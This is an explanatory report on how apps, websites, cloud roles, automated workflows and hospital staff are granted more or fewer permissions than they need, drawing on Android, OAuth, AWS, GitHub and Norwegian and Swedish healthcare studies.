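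Many developers now use language models to write their code, and that code can repeat old mistakes. Liao and Xing gave 30 Android programming tasks to three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and to the coding tool Cursor. Each produced between 46 and 59 risky pieces of code, counting careless storage and logging as well as permissions. When they added their own guidelines to the instructions, the count fell to zero for all four. The guidelines cover the same kinds of mistake as the tasks, so this mainly shows that the models could follow specific advice.

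### Telling developers what similar apps request

In August 2017, Google began warning developers when their app requested a permission that hardly any similar app used. The system, described in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019), represents each app as a list of 200 numbers, based on its description, name and category and on which other apps people click after viewing it. Apps with similar numbers count as peers, and nearly every app has between 150 and 200 peers. At first, the system sent a warning if fewer than 1% of an app's peers requested the permission. Google raised the threshold to 3% in September 2018.

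Developers can see the warning in a report before they publish, and they can ignore it. It includes the permission's name, the share of similar apps that use it, and notes that users prefer apps with fewer requests and that unnecessary requests can affect the app's visibility in the store.

By February 2019, the system had flagged 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps, and developers had removed at least one permission from 59% of those apps, which is the result Google publicised. But they removed only 20% of the flagged permissions. Most of the permissions they removed, 45,866 in all, had not been flagged, perhaps because the warning prompted developers to review the whole list.

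Some of the warned apps would have dropped permissions anyway. Peddinti and colleagues compared them with about 12,000 other apps that had equally unusual permissions but whose developers did not receive the report. Of those, 45% removed a permission, so the warning was associated with an increase of 14 percentage points. The warned apps also removed more permissions each, 2.7 on average against 1.7. Google did not assign apps to the two groups at random, and developers who receive test reports before release may already be more careful, so the true effect could be smaller.

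Developers' responses to the warnings varied widely by permission. They removed the permission to list the accounts on a phone from 65% of the apps warned about it, but removed the camera permission from only 7%. Some of the apps that kept the camera permission may have needed it for a feature their competitors lacked. The system could not check this, because it compared apps' permission requests without examining what their code did. It would also miss an unnecessary permission that most similar apps requested.

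It is hard to tell why the warning worked, because it both pointed out library permissions that developers might not have noticed and told them that excess permissions might drive users away. The method also depends on having many similar apps to compare. A company could use it for an agent that sorts invoices if hundreds of others had set up agents for the same job, but not for a request that nobody has made before.

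## OAuth scopes and the limits of a coarse menu

Most of the Android mistakes were avoidable, because the right permission existed and the developer chose a different one or added an unnecessary one. With OAuth, the right permission may not exist, because providers often offer only coarse permissions.

Uber, for example, wants to read flight confirmation emails so that it can offer customers a car when they land. It needs only the flight's date and time, but Gmail has no permission that narrow, so Uber has to ask for access to every message in the mailbox (Li, Tian and Jin, *OAuthHub*, 2026). This is a forced over-grant, meaning that even the narrowest permission that lets the app work includes access it doesn't need.

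Li and colleagues tested filters for a similar job, collecting receipts for an expense app, on 500 of their own emails, and the filters discarded 96%. If access to each email counts as one permission, the mailbox permission has a precision of about 4% for that job, however careful the developer is.

Menus can be coarse in what they let an app do as well as what they let it see. In *Analyzing Excessive Permission Requests in Google Workspace Add-ons*, Wan, Yan and colleagues studied add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, Google Docs and similar services. MathType, which puts equations into documents, needs to see and change a document, but Google bundles those rights with the right to share it. Zoom's add-on for Gmail needs only an email's subject line to name a meeting, but has to request access to the whole email.

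Wan and colleagues built a tool that compares an add-on's permissions with its description, its behaviour in testing and, where available, its code. It flagged 2,091 of 3,756 add-ons (56%) as having at least one unneeded permission. On 100 hand-labelled add-ons, it missed 5 of the 66 with excess permissions and wrongly flagged none. The most common unneeded permission was the right to delete things, found in 1,484 add-ons.

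The researchers then looked for causes in 50 of the flagged add-ons. They blamed bundled permissions in 30, permissions that covered too much data in 20, and needless requests by the developer in 12. Some add-ons had more than one cause, but by this count at least 38 of the 50 had excess permissions only because of Google's menu.

### What websites request at login

Most people know OAuth from buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The company behind the button, called the identity provider, confirms who the user is and passes some account data to the website. A site that uses the login only to recognise returning users needs very little of this data.

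Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023), in *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething*, sent a crawler to 100,000 popular websites in October 2021 to click any OAuth login buttons and record what each site requested. It found OAuth login on 6,211 sites, 7.23% of those it could reach. The true share is probably much higher, because the crawler missed a login button on 18 of 100 sites that the researchers rechecked by hand. Of the 6,211 sites, 18.53% requested more than minimal data from at least one provider.

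"Minimal" here means the least that a provider allows a site to request, typically an email address or a basic profile. Twitter's narrowest option gave far more access, letting a site read the user's tweets and see which accounts the user followed, muted or blocked, but a site that chose it still counted as minimal. The 18.53% therefore covers only requests that go beyond a provider's narrowest option, however much access that option includes.

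| Provider | Permissions offered | Sites using it | Sites requesting more than the minimum | Provider reviews extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23 | 35 | 83% | No |
| Twitter | 3 | 654 | 75% | No |
| Line | 11 | 375 | 47% | Yes |
| Facebook | 16 | 4,743 | 8% | Yes |
| Google | 269 | 3,400 | 3% | Yes |
| Apple | 3 | 604 | 0% | No |

Microsoft had the highest rate, but on only 35 sites. Twitter accounted for 43% of the sites that went beyond the minimum. Dimova and colleagues attribute this to its menu of three options: read, read and write, and read and write plus direct messages. They argue that websites have little incentive to request only the minimum, since even the first option grants a lot of access. The number of options can't be the whole explanation, though. Apple also offered three and no site went beyond the minimum, while Microsoft offered 23 and had the highest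 rate.

Changing the menu seems to change what sites request. *A Longitudinal Characterization of the Third-Party Authentication Landscape* (Järpehult, Josefsson Ågren and colleagues, 2022) compared login requests on popular websites between 2014 and 2021. At the start, nearly all the Facebook and Google logins asked for more than basic information. By 2019, 43 of 51 Facebook logins and all the Google ones asked only for basic information. In between, Facebook had restricted what its interface offered and Google had closed its social network, Google+. Websites may also have become more careful after 2018, when it emerged that the firm Cambridge Analytica had taken data on 50 million Facebook users. But Twitter kept its policy, and all 13 Twitter logins in the 2021 sample still requested more than basic information.

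Dimova and colleagues also tested whether sites needed the extra data. They picked 100 sites that requested it, cut each request down to the minimum and tried to log in. On 65 sites, nothing changed. Another 24 asked the user to type in the missing information, and 8 of those asked for it even when they had received it through OAuth. The other 11 failed or showed an error. The researchers looked only at the first page after login, so some of the 65 may have used the data elsewhere.

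The menu can't explain all of this excess either. Among sites that offered both Facebook and Google login, 136 requested the user's birthday through Facebook but only 30 did so through Google, although both providers make it available.

### When apps need the data

An OAuth permission usually doesn't limit when an app may use it. Once Uber has access to a mailbox, it could check for new messages all day without the user noticing. Li and colleagues argue that most apps don't need this freedom, because they need data only at installation, when the user does something in the app, or on a regular schedule.

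The researchers based this claim on 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software. They chose apps from every category and stopped once the last ten had added no new kinds of data. They had no access to the source code, so two researchers independently inferred each app's needs from its description. Seven apps needed data only at installation, for instance to set up an account. Another 36 needed it when the user did something, such as editing a diagram that the app then saved to Google Drive. The other 19 needed it on a schedule, like a digital picture frame that fetches new photos every day. By the same method, the researchers judged that 50 of the 62 apps requested more data than they needed.

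They then looked for exceptions among 218 apps from the Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub marketplaces. Only six needed access at unpredictable times. One was a plugin for Jenkins, which builds a program whenever its code changes. A colleague might propose a change while the account's owner is offline, and the build shouldn't have to wait for the owner to return. Descriptions can leave out background work, so the real number of exceptions may be higher. It would have to be many times higher to overturn the claim.

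The OAuthHub system runs a program on the user's own phone or computer that sits between the provider and the app. Uber's developers would write a short list of steps: fetch the emails, keep those that mention flights, extract the dates and send them to Uber. The user approves the list, and the program carries it out at the times the developers have declared.

This stops Uber from getting emails it doesn't need and from looking in the mailbox whenever it likes, both of which the ordinary Gmail permission allows. The broad token still exists, but it now sits on the user's device, where an intruder might find it. The system can't serve the six exceptions, and it is too slow for very large files. An app that runs on a schedule may also have to wait until the device is back online.

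Eighteen computer science students tried the system on four programming tasks. They took 9.1 minutes per task on average, compared with 18.0 using Google's ordinary interface, and everyone finished. Their filters discarded 96% of the emails in the receipts task and 97% of the calendar events in another. People can evidently write a narrow list quickly if they have a notation for it and know what they need. However, the researchers had told the students what they needed, with instructions such as to get all upcoming Zoom meetings, whereas a developer with a new product has to work that out first.

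### Permissions beyond the stated function

In 2026, OhAuth, a research project of the identity-security company Offroad, carried out a larger audit of 2,890 public listings on the Google Workspace and GitHub marketplaces. According to Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*, 677 of the apps, or 23%, requested at least one permission beyond their stated function.

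The audit's headline figure is higher, at 918 apps or 32%, because it counts apps with any of several risk signals. These include publisher websites that no longer work (206 apps), publisher domains that anyone could buy (89) and AI features with broad write access (49). Someone who buys an abandoned domain might be able to take over the app and its permissions. That risk is serious, but it doesn't depend on how well the developer listed the permissions the app needed.

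Most of the 677 apps requested the right kind of access but too much of it. Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that this was true of about 90% of the flagged Google apps, while the rest requested access unrelated to their purpose. On GitHub, the figures were about 60% and 40%. Shteyn also said that many of the Google apps could have used an existing narrower permission, and that fewer had no suitable alternative.

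That can be consistent with Wan and colleagues, who mostly blamed Google's menu, because an app can be limited by the menu and still request more access than it needs. Suppose an add-on edits whichever spreadsheet the user has open. It can request access to all of the user's spreadsheets or only the ones it is used with. Both options include the right to delete, but the developer can avoid access to the other spreadsheets by choosing the second. About two thirds of the add-ons in Wan and colleagues' study requested access to all files. Some may need it, but probably not most.

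The three rates of excess, 23%, 56% and 81%, differ partly for the same reason. Li and colleagues, who reported the 81% rate, counted an app as excessive if it could write anywhere in Google Drive but needed only one folder. Many of the same apps would pass under a looser standard.

### What users remember granting

Users could in principle refuse an OAuth request that is too broad. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, asked 432 Google users about access they had given to outside apps. For 214 of them, a browser extension then listed the apps that had access. Of the 95 people in this group who had said they had never granted access or weren't sure, 52 had granted it.

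The researchers showed up to three connected apps to each of the 143 participants who had any. A third couldn't remember approving at least one of these apps, 49% hadn't known that at least one could access data in their Google account, and 61% thought at least one permission was unnecessary. About 80% rarely or never reviewed their connected apps. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) suggests that companies don't do much better: nearly half of the 22,332 apps connected to 21 companies' Google accounts had gone unused for 90 days.

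Still, for five of the six most common permissions, over 70% of participants were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. They considered full control of their email more necessary than access to their "personal info". An email app clearly needs some access to email, and the consent screen doesn't show that the app might need only the titles. Some participants also assumed that Google had vetted the apps. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google."

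Users may object more to a broad request when they see a narrower alternative. In an online survey of about 100 people by Li and colleagues, 42.5% said they would be unlikely to approve Zoom's ordinary request for full access to their calendar, compared with 12% for a version limited to events with Zoom links. The request was hypothetical, and respondents had no meeting to join. If real users behave at all similarly, developers have some reason to narrow their requests when they can.

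### Would finer menus help?

Providers can remedy this by offering narrower permissions. Google Calendar has added one that shows only when a person is free or busy, so a scheduling app that needs nothing else no longer has to read the events themselves. This solves the problem for a developer who knows what the app needs and wants to ask for no more.

One app needs receipts, another hotel bookings and a third flight dates. Li and colleagues doubt that providers could build permissions for every such need, or that developers would learn them all. Each new permission also has to work alongside the old ones for years.

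A longer menu also gives developers more chances to leave out a permission they need. If Gmail replaced its mailbox permission with separate ones for receipts, invoices, tickets and so on, an expense app would need several of them, and the small chances of forgetting each one would add up quickly, as the earlier calculation showed. The mailbox permission is excessive, but it covers every email. A developer who isn't sure which kinds of email matter may well select them all, which takes more work and grants the same excessive access. The add-ons that request all files when they could request a few suggest that many developers don't use narrower options even when the choice is simple.

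GitHub's fine-grained tokens would be a good place to measure this trade-off, but there seem to be no published figures on how often people leave out a permission or go back to a classic token. The available evidence is about inconvenience. The code-review tool Review Board added support for the new tokens only in 2026, more than three years after their launch. Review Board's *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs* (2026) explains that a fine-grained token doesn't report its permissions when a program uses it, as a classic token does, so the tool has to attempt an operation to find out whether the token has the permissions it needs.

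Granular consent instead lets the user approve some of the requested permissions and refuse others. Google proposed this in 2018, but Balash and colleagues found that popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom still had all-or-nothing screens in September 2021. Only 5 of the 33 identity providers that Dimova and colleagues found in use offered a choice. Facebook was one of them, but it hid the choice behind an extra click and ticked every box in advance. Dimova and colleagues suspect that some sites request more from Facebook because users can remove what they don't like. If so, granular consent lets users correct the developer's list but also makes that list worse to begin with.

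Their login test suggests that users often lose nothing by refusing extra permissions. This is probably less true of apps whose main function depends on the data. An expense app can't collect receipts from a mailbox it isn't allowed to read, so if the only permission available covers the whole mailbox, the user has to grant all of it or go without the service.

OAuthHub avoids a fixed menu by letting developers combine filters, but a filter can also miss relevant data. The Uber filter looks for the word "flight", so it could miss a flight confirmation written in German. The developer can add more words, but the user then has to approve the new version.

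Uber can collect such failures and correct the filter because it looks for the same thing in every mailbox. An AI agent arranging one person's journey home from the airport might need the flight confirmation, a hotel's email and a friend's message offering a lift. A filter for travel bookings would miss the friend's message, and nobody would think to allow for it without already knowing about the offer.

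## Cloud roles and permissions that are never used

Companies that rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google can choose from many narrow permissions. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) counted over 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, so a cloud role, unlike Uber's access to Gmail, rarely has to be broad because no narrower permission exists. Yet when security companies compare the permissions that cloud roles grant with the ones people and programs use, they find that almost all go unused.

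### Published figures

The best-known figures come from companies that sell products for finding and removing unused permissions. Microsoft's 2021 report promotes its product CloudKnox, and its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* promotes the successor, Entra Permissions Management. Security Boulevard's *Mismanaged IAM Can Lead to Data Breaches* covers a 2022 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* ends with an invitation to book a sales meeting. In the table, an "identity" is anything that can hold permissions, such as an employee's account, a program or a role.

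| Publisher | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 150 organisations | Not stated | Over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions |
| Unit 42, 2022 | 680,000 identities in 200 organisations | Not given by Security Boulevard | 99% of identities had excess permissions |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | 90 days for inactive identities, otherwise not stated | Identities used 1% of their permissions |
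| Oso, 2026 | 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions | 90 days | Workers used 4% of their permissions |

These four results use different measures, and a company that sells a remedy has a reason to pick the most alarming one. Unit 42's 99% is a share of identities, so an account with one surplus permission counts as much as an account with every permission. Microsoft says the gap grew between its two reports, but the 2021 figure is the share of identities below a threshold and the 2023 figure is an overall rate. A better comparison uses another figure from the 2021 report, that 95% of permissions went unused. By that measure, the share in use fell from about 5% to 1%.

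Academic researchers with no product to sell found an even larger gap in *Permissions on the Loose*, a study of public projects built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. They inferred the needed permissions from the source code, which avoids the problem of short logs. The average application had about 419 permissions and needed 1.55, a precision of about 0.4%.

However, only 47.7% of the applications had any excess. Both results can be true because a few very large grants dominate the average. Suppose nine developers each grant exactly the two permissions their program needs, and a tenth, who also needs two, grants all 10,000 that the service offers. Together they need only 20 of the 10,018 permissions they granted, or 0.2%, although nine of the ten lists were perfect.

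### Why 1% used does not mean 99% wrong

The tenth developer in that example granted 9,998 excess permissions by typing an asterisk instead of making a list. On Amazon's storage service, `s3:*` grants all 106 available actions, and in *Permissions on the Loose* the applications with such wildcards had an average overprivilege ratio 274 times that of the others. The usage figure is the same whether the person who used the wildcard didn't know which actions the program needed or knew and didn't want to type them.

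Sharing one role among several programs has a similar effect. One application in the study manages a task list with five functions that share a policy granting six database permissions. Each function needs only one, so 83% of its permissions are excess, although the application as a whole probably uses most of the six. The study's overprivilege ratio was about 96 for policies shared across an application, but only 3.6 where developers had written a policy for each function. The 3.6 comes closest to measuring how well people do when they try to write a specific list. It is still worse than the typical Android manifest, and developers who write separate policies may be more careful than most.

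The person responsible for a role often did not write its list of permissions, because many roles use ready-made policies, whose contents the cloud company can change. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy meant to let its support staff see only descriptions of them. This gave customers with that policy a new over-grant they had not chosen. Business software has similar templates. Oso found that companies managed over 80% of access to Salesforce, a system for customer records, through fixed profiles that bundle many permissions together. Because a profile describes a kind of employee, it may be a reasonable guess about salespeople in general without fitting any particular salesperson well.

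Administrators' accounts lower the usage figures further. Over half the identities in Microsoft's 2023 data were "super admins", which can do everything. The employees whose logs Sanders and Yue studied performed about 66 distinct actions in a month. On a platform with 10,000 permissions, a super admin who worked like these employees would use 0.7% of them, and would have to perform 500 different kinds of operation to reach 5%. The percentage also falls whenever the cloud company adds a service, even if nobody's work or judgement has changed.

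Over 60% of the identities in Microsoft's 2023 data had used none of their permissions in 90 days. In Oso's data, workers who took any action used 17% of their permissions, compared with 4% for all workers. If Oso calculated both rates in the same way, about three quarters of all the permissions belonged to people who never used the application during the period. Some of them may have needed the application when they received access and then moved to another project, so the original list of permissions may have been right, and the mistake was not removing them after the move.

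Some unused permissions are there for emergencies. If a company needs to rebuild its main database about once in five years, a given 90-day period has only about a 5% chance of including a rebuild. A company that has had no recent emergencies will therefore appear to have granted more unnecessary permissions than one that has just had several.

Some choices of method make the gap look smaller. Oso counts the permission to read documents as used if a worker opens one document, even if they could open a thousand. When it counted individual records instead, it found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. A measure that combined unused permissions with unopened records would show a lower rate of use than either measure alone.

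### Why roles grow and rarely shrink

Suppose an administrator sets up a role for a program that compiles a sales report every night, and forgets to let it read one folder. The program stops with an error on the first night. The sales team complains, the administrator adds a permission, and the next report arrives on time. Since the change worked, the administrator has little reason to check whether a narrower permission would have been enough.

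Suppose the administrator instead gives the program everything it needs plus the right to delete the folder. The report arrives, so nobody complains, and nobody will discover the extra permission unless they look for it. Removing it brings the administrator no visible benefit, and if the program turns out to need it, the sales team will blame the administrator. By the threshold rule described earlier, an administrator in this position should grant any permission that has even a small chance of being needed.

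Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) describe the same asymmetry in *Multiview* and add that the repairs are often too broad. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined how administrators dealt with wrongful refusals, and Shen and colleagues cite its finding that the fixes introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases. The 2017 study traces many of these misconfigurations to trial and error. Error messages often don't identify the rule that caused the refusal, so administrators loosen one setting after another until the request goes through.

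An example from Shen and colleagues shows that several different fixes for an access problem can look equally successful. Alice, a volunteer at a university, needs to read the applications submitted in 2021, but the web server allows only staff into the applications folder. The administrator could write a new rule that lets Alice into the 2021 subfolder. Letting her into the whole folder is easier, but it also exposes every other year's applications. Adding her to the staff group would also work, but it would give her access to everything else staff can see. The example is adapted from a real case in which the most popular answer on an online forum was to switch off the web server's access control completely.

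If 38.1% of repairs grant too much, and each repair is independent, a role repaired five times has only a 9% chance of having avoided an over-grant. This is only a rough illustration, because the rate may be different for cloud roles and a careless administrator will probably repeat the same mistake. But it suggests that a list can start out too short and end up too long. An auditor who examined the sales role after three years would find excess permissions, and could easily conclude that its author had asked for too many at the start, when in fact the author had left out some it needed.

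Better information about the possible repairs seems to help a lot. Shen and colleagues built a tool that tests changes to the settings, keeps those that would allow the refused request while granting as little as possible, and shows what else each change would let people do. They gave five real access problems to 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. With the tool, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%, and diagnosis took 62% less time. The tool gave participants no new reason to care about security, so incentives alone can't explain all the bad repairs. However, the participants weren't under pressure from frustrated coworkers waiting for access.

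The tool acts only when somebody reports a refusal, so it does nothing about access that people no longer need. An unneeded permission causes no error, and neither does an old access key (a long-lived password that programs use) as long as it works. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of the monitoring company's customers, tracks old keys but does not compare permissions granted with permissions used. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of AWS user accounts with a key more than three years old rose from 20% to 30%. The share rose from about 17% to 29% for program accounts on Google Cloud, but fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% on Microsoft's platform.

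### What happens when nobody writes a list

GitHub can automatically run a project's routine tasks, such as testing the code whenever someone changes it. The developer describes these tasks in a file called a workflow, and each run receives a temporary token that gives it access to the repository. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% had more access than they should, because they could change the repository as well as read it.

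That figure reflects GitHub's default more than developers' judgement. The researchers checked whether each workflow file had a field setting the token's permissions, and only about 900 did. The rest received the default, which at the time was permission to read and write everything in the repository. GitHub introduced the field only in April 2021, about three months before the end of the period from which the researchers drew their repositories (GitHub, 2021). Many of the developers had therefore written their workflows before they could list any permissions.

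The study also didn't check whether each workflow needed write access. Koishybayev and colleagues found their repositories by searching for changes and comments made by GitHub's own workflow account, so many of the workflows in the sample must have needed some. Most of them probably still had more access than they needed, because the default covered issues, software packages, deployments and more, and few workflows write to all of these. Of the 900 workflows whose developers did set permissions, 62% were read-only.

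GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, had the opposite default. Its automated jobs could not change the project's code unless a developer created a key and passed it to the job. Developers on the two sites did much the same work and probably knew about as much about which permissions it required. A developer who didn't think about permissions would end up with write access to the code on GitHub but not on GitLab.

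In February 2023, GitHub called its old default "too permissive" and made tokens read-only by default for new organisations, but it left existing organisations unchanged (GitHub, 2023). Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compared the 2022 and 2024 versions of 18,938 workflows from popular, active repositories.

| Where the workflow sets permissions | December 2022 | September 2024 |
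|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 84.7% | 74.9% |
| Once for the whole workflow | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| Separately for individual jobs | 6.3% | 9.5% |

More than three years after GitHub introduced the field, about three quarters of these workflows still did not list their permissions. Some may have been read-only anyway, since a repository's owner can change the default in its settings, and Huang and Lin did not examine those settings. But these projects had active developers, and GitHub was promoting better practice throughout the period. If these developers mostly left the default alone, less experienced people are unlikely to do better.

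Datadog found a similar pattern in newer cloud services for running AI models. Microsoft's service creates long-lived keys automatically, and 97% of organisations leave that setting unchanged. On Amazon's service, only 17% of organisations use such keys. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Microsoft figure counts organisations that have the keys, whether or not they use them.

A narrow default makes missing permissions easier to notice, but it does not make anyone better at foreseeing what a workflow needs. Under a read-only default, a workflow that publishes a new version of a program will fail on its first run, and its developer will have to add a permission. An unneeded write permission, by contrast, could go unnoticed for years.

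### Narrowing a role from its logs

Software can supply some of the missing feedback by recording which permissions a job uses. GitHub (2023) released a tool that does this for workflows and recommends the smallest set of permissions that would have been enough. Amazon's tool for drafting cloud policies, mentioned earlier, does much the same. The method is to run the job with broad access for a while, combine the permissions used in all the recorded runs, have someone review the combined list, and then enforce it.

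*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) discusses a job that illustrates this. To check the formatting of a project's documentation, the job downloads the code, finds out which files a pull request changes, and posts comments about any problems on that pull request. If the job started with GitHub's old default permissions, the log from a few runs would support the following changes to four of them.

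| Resource | Original access | Highest access in the log | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Write | Read | Read |
| Pull requests | Write | Write | Write |
| Issues | Write | None | None |
| Deployments | Write | None | None |

Even the narrower role grants too much, because GitHub gives one token to the whole job. Only the last step needs to write to pull requests, but the step that finds the changed files can do so too. That step uses a popular third-party component that attackers took over in March 2025, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories. Moazen and colleagues built a system that logs and limits each step separately. In 38 of the 39 jobs they ran successfully, at least one step did not use all of the job's permissions. The number falls to 14 if permissions to read public data don't count. They had picked jobs whose permissions already looked too broad, so neither number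 measures how common the problem is.

A role based on a log can also be too narrow. The component that finds changed files needs permission to get the list from GitHub when a pull request starts the job, but not when someone changes the code directly, because it then compares two versions of the files itself. If every recorded run began with a direct change, the new role would lack the permission needed for the first pull request. Another component opens a pull request only if the job has altered a file, so the log of a week in which no files were altered wouldn't show the permission it needs. Moazen and colleagues reduced this risk by working out every event that could start each workflow and triggering them all, which was possible because a workflow file lists those events.

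The recording can miss permissions that a job needs. Two of the jobs uploaded packaged software to a GitHub server that GitHub's tool did not monitor, so the tool failed to report the permission they needed. Logs can also make a role too broad, since a component that misuses a permission during the recording will appear to need it. Moazen and colleagues therefore call a policy derived from logs "a *proposal*, rather than a proof of least privilege". *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) notes that the policies Amazon's tool generates may be too strict, and that administrators can loosen them.

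A shorter recording is more likely to miss a permission that the task needs. Nam, Kwon and colleagues, in *Dynamic Privilege Validation in AWS Environments via CloudTrail-Athena Analysis*, tried the method on six staged examples and proposed removing or narrowing any permission that went unused for 30 days. If each run has a chance q of using a permission, and runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)^n. After 30 runs, there is a 4% chance that the log has missed a permission used in one run in ten, and a 74% chance that it has missed one used in one run in a hundred.

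To measure how well a log predicts later needs, Sanders and Yue derived policies from one period and tested them on the next. They rejected the common alternative of setting aside random entries from the same period. If an employee changes jobs halfway through that period, random selection puts some records of the new job into the data used to write the policy, so the policy seems to predict the change. An administrator writing a role would not have those later records.

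The method works well for a nightly backup, which does nearly the same thing each time and has usually run many times before anyone narrows its role. For a program that has never run, software can draw up a first list of permissions from the code. Moazen and colleagues compared their logs with lists that another team's tool had produced this way. Of the 46 cases where both had data, 33 matched, 10 lists included access that the logs did not show, and 3 left out access that a run had used. In one of those 3 cases, a component saved its changes by starting a separate program, which the tool did not follow.

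When an AI agent gets a new request, there is no log or finished code to analyse. Its owner can consult logs of earlier requests, but these help only to the extent that the new request is similar. With no earlier runs, n is zero in the formula above, and the chance of having missed any given permission is 100%. The owner could let the agent do the task once with broad access and narrow the scope afterwards, but somebody would still have to choose the scope for the first attempt without a log.

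## Why unfamiliar work needs permissions nobody listed

Hospitals often have to grant permissions before anyone knows what the work will involve. Even when the same doctors and nurses stay for years, nobody knows on Monday whose records a doctor will need on Thursday, because a patient may change wards, turn out to have a different illness, or have a relative who calls with a question.

Most record systems attach permissions to roles, so a nurse on a surgical ward can read the records of that ward's patients. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, calls care processes "often unpredictable and hard to map to strict access control rules". A system that allows only the access listed in advance could prevent a doctor from seeing a patient's allergies. Hospitals therefore let staff override the rules, and the log of these overrides gives some idea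 of how much needed access the rules leave out.

### How often hospital staff override the rules

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, describes Norwegian systems with two exception mechanisms. "Actualisation" is for ordinary work that the rules don't cover. The user opens the record by picking a reason from a list. Emergency access has stricter safeguards, which typically include a written reason, a password, a time limit and access to only part of the record at once. The systems log the use of both.

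In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital system that made extensive use of exceptions to its access rules. They concluded that staff used them too often, and in too many parts of the hospital's work, for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons staff recorded were standard phrases or said very little. The more informative reasons suggested how the hospital could meet the same needs through its normal rules.

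Hystad reports figures from Røstad's thesis on eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used actualisation 54,096 times, or 17% of all record views, and emergency access 67 times, or 0.07%. The two percentages can't be based on the same total, because the first implies about 318,000 views and the second about 96,000. The 17% is therefore uncertain, but an investigation at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found a similar rate, about 15% of opened documents. Either way, emergencies account for very few of the exceptions.

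If each record a doctor opens has an independent 17% chance of needing an exception, a doctor who opens ten records a day would need at least one exception on 84% of days. In practice, exceptions probably cluster among people who work across several wards, and many of their colleagues would need far fewer.

The exception rate also differs somewhat from the rate of under-grants, because some exceptions are illegitimate and some needs never reach the log. In a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that Hystad cites, 17.6% admitted having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. Needs go unlogged when staff can't or don't use the exception, and 26.5% in the same survey said that missing access had stopped them from doing some of their tasks. Norwegian hospitals evidently had over-grants at the same time as under-grants, since 51.9% of 264 staff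 in another survey agreed at least partly that they could read about patients they weren't responsible for.

Many of the exceptions were predictable in kind. The record system from DIPS, Norway's largest supplier to hospitals, comes with 15 standard reasons for opening a record outside the normal rules. They include an enquiry from a relative, a test result from outside the hospital, a request for an opinion from another ward, and teaching. The designers knew such things would happen, but not which relative would ring about which patient, or who would take the call.

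An agent's owner can be in the same position. The developer with the GitHub project may expect the open issues to link to discussions in other repositories but not know which ones.

### Predicting missing permissions from past use

Software can find some of the missing permissions by looking at what similar people have used. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter tested this in *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (2008), using data from a Carnegie Mellon University system that let people open doors with their phones. Someone without permission could ask for it at the door, but had to wait for a person with the authority to grant it.

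The researchers used association rule mining, which, like Google's role recommendations, looks for permissions that people tend to need together. Suppose ten people have opened both the laboratory and the machine room, and eight of them have also opened the storeroom. The rule "laboratory and machine room, therefore storeroom" then has a confidence of 80%. If the rule is reliable enough, the system asks whoever controls the storeroom to decide whether to let the other two in. The answer also helps the system drop rules that lead to bad suggestions.

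The method correctly predicted 58% of the intended policy (the access that the people in charge wanted others to have). It cut the number of delayed accesses by 43% without increasing the total time people spent dealing with the system. The second figure matters more to someone trying to get through a door, because a correct prediction saves time only if it comes before the first attempt.

That is a useful gain, but more than half of the waits remained, even though the set of doors was fixed and there was only one thing to do with each. The method also depends on other people having used a door before, so it can't help the first person who needs a new one and is of little help to somebody who has just arrived.

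*A Framework for the Automatic Discovery of Policy from Healthcare Access Logs* argues that established access-control methods work poorly in hospitals because there is no feasible way to produce the rules they need. It proposes deriving a model of how staff work together from the access logs, and reports a test of this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. This approach has the same limits as creating a cloud role from a log.

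### Hospitals that did not analyse what staff need

Some hospitals have poor lists of permissions because they never tried to find out what their staff need. In Sweden, care providers must analyse those needs, and the risks of access, before giving anyone access to patient records. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data* (2020) reports that seven of the eight providers audited had not done this analysis, and the eighth's had shortcomings. Seven of the eight also failed to limit access to what staff strictly needed for their work. The authority fined seven providers between 2.5 and 30 million kronor each.

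Under guidance from the authority (IMY, its Swedish initials), a provider can't skip the analysis even if it trains its staff, gives them written instructions or checks the logs, or if patients can block access to their own data.

The audit shows that a legal duty to predict staff needs may not be enough without close enforcement. It doesn't show that those needs are impossible to predict, since most of the providers had made no serious prediction. Difficulty could still be part of the reason they hadn't made one, because a hospital that expects its analysis to be out of date within a month has less reason to start.

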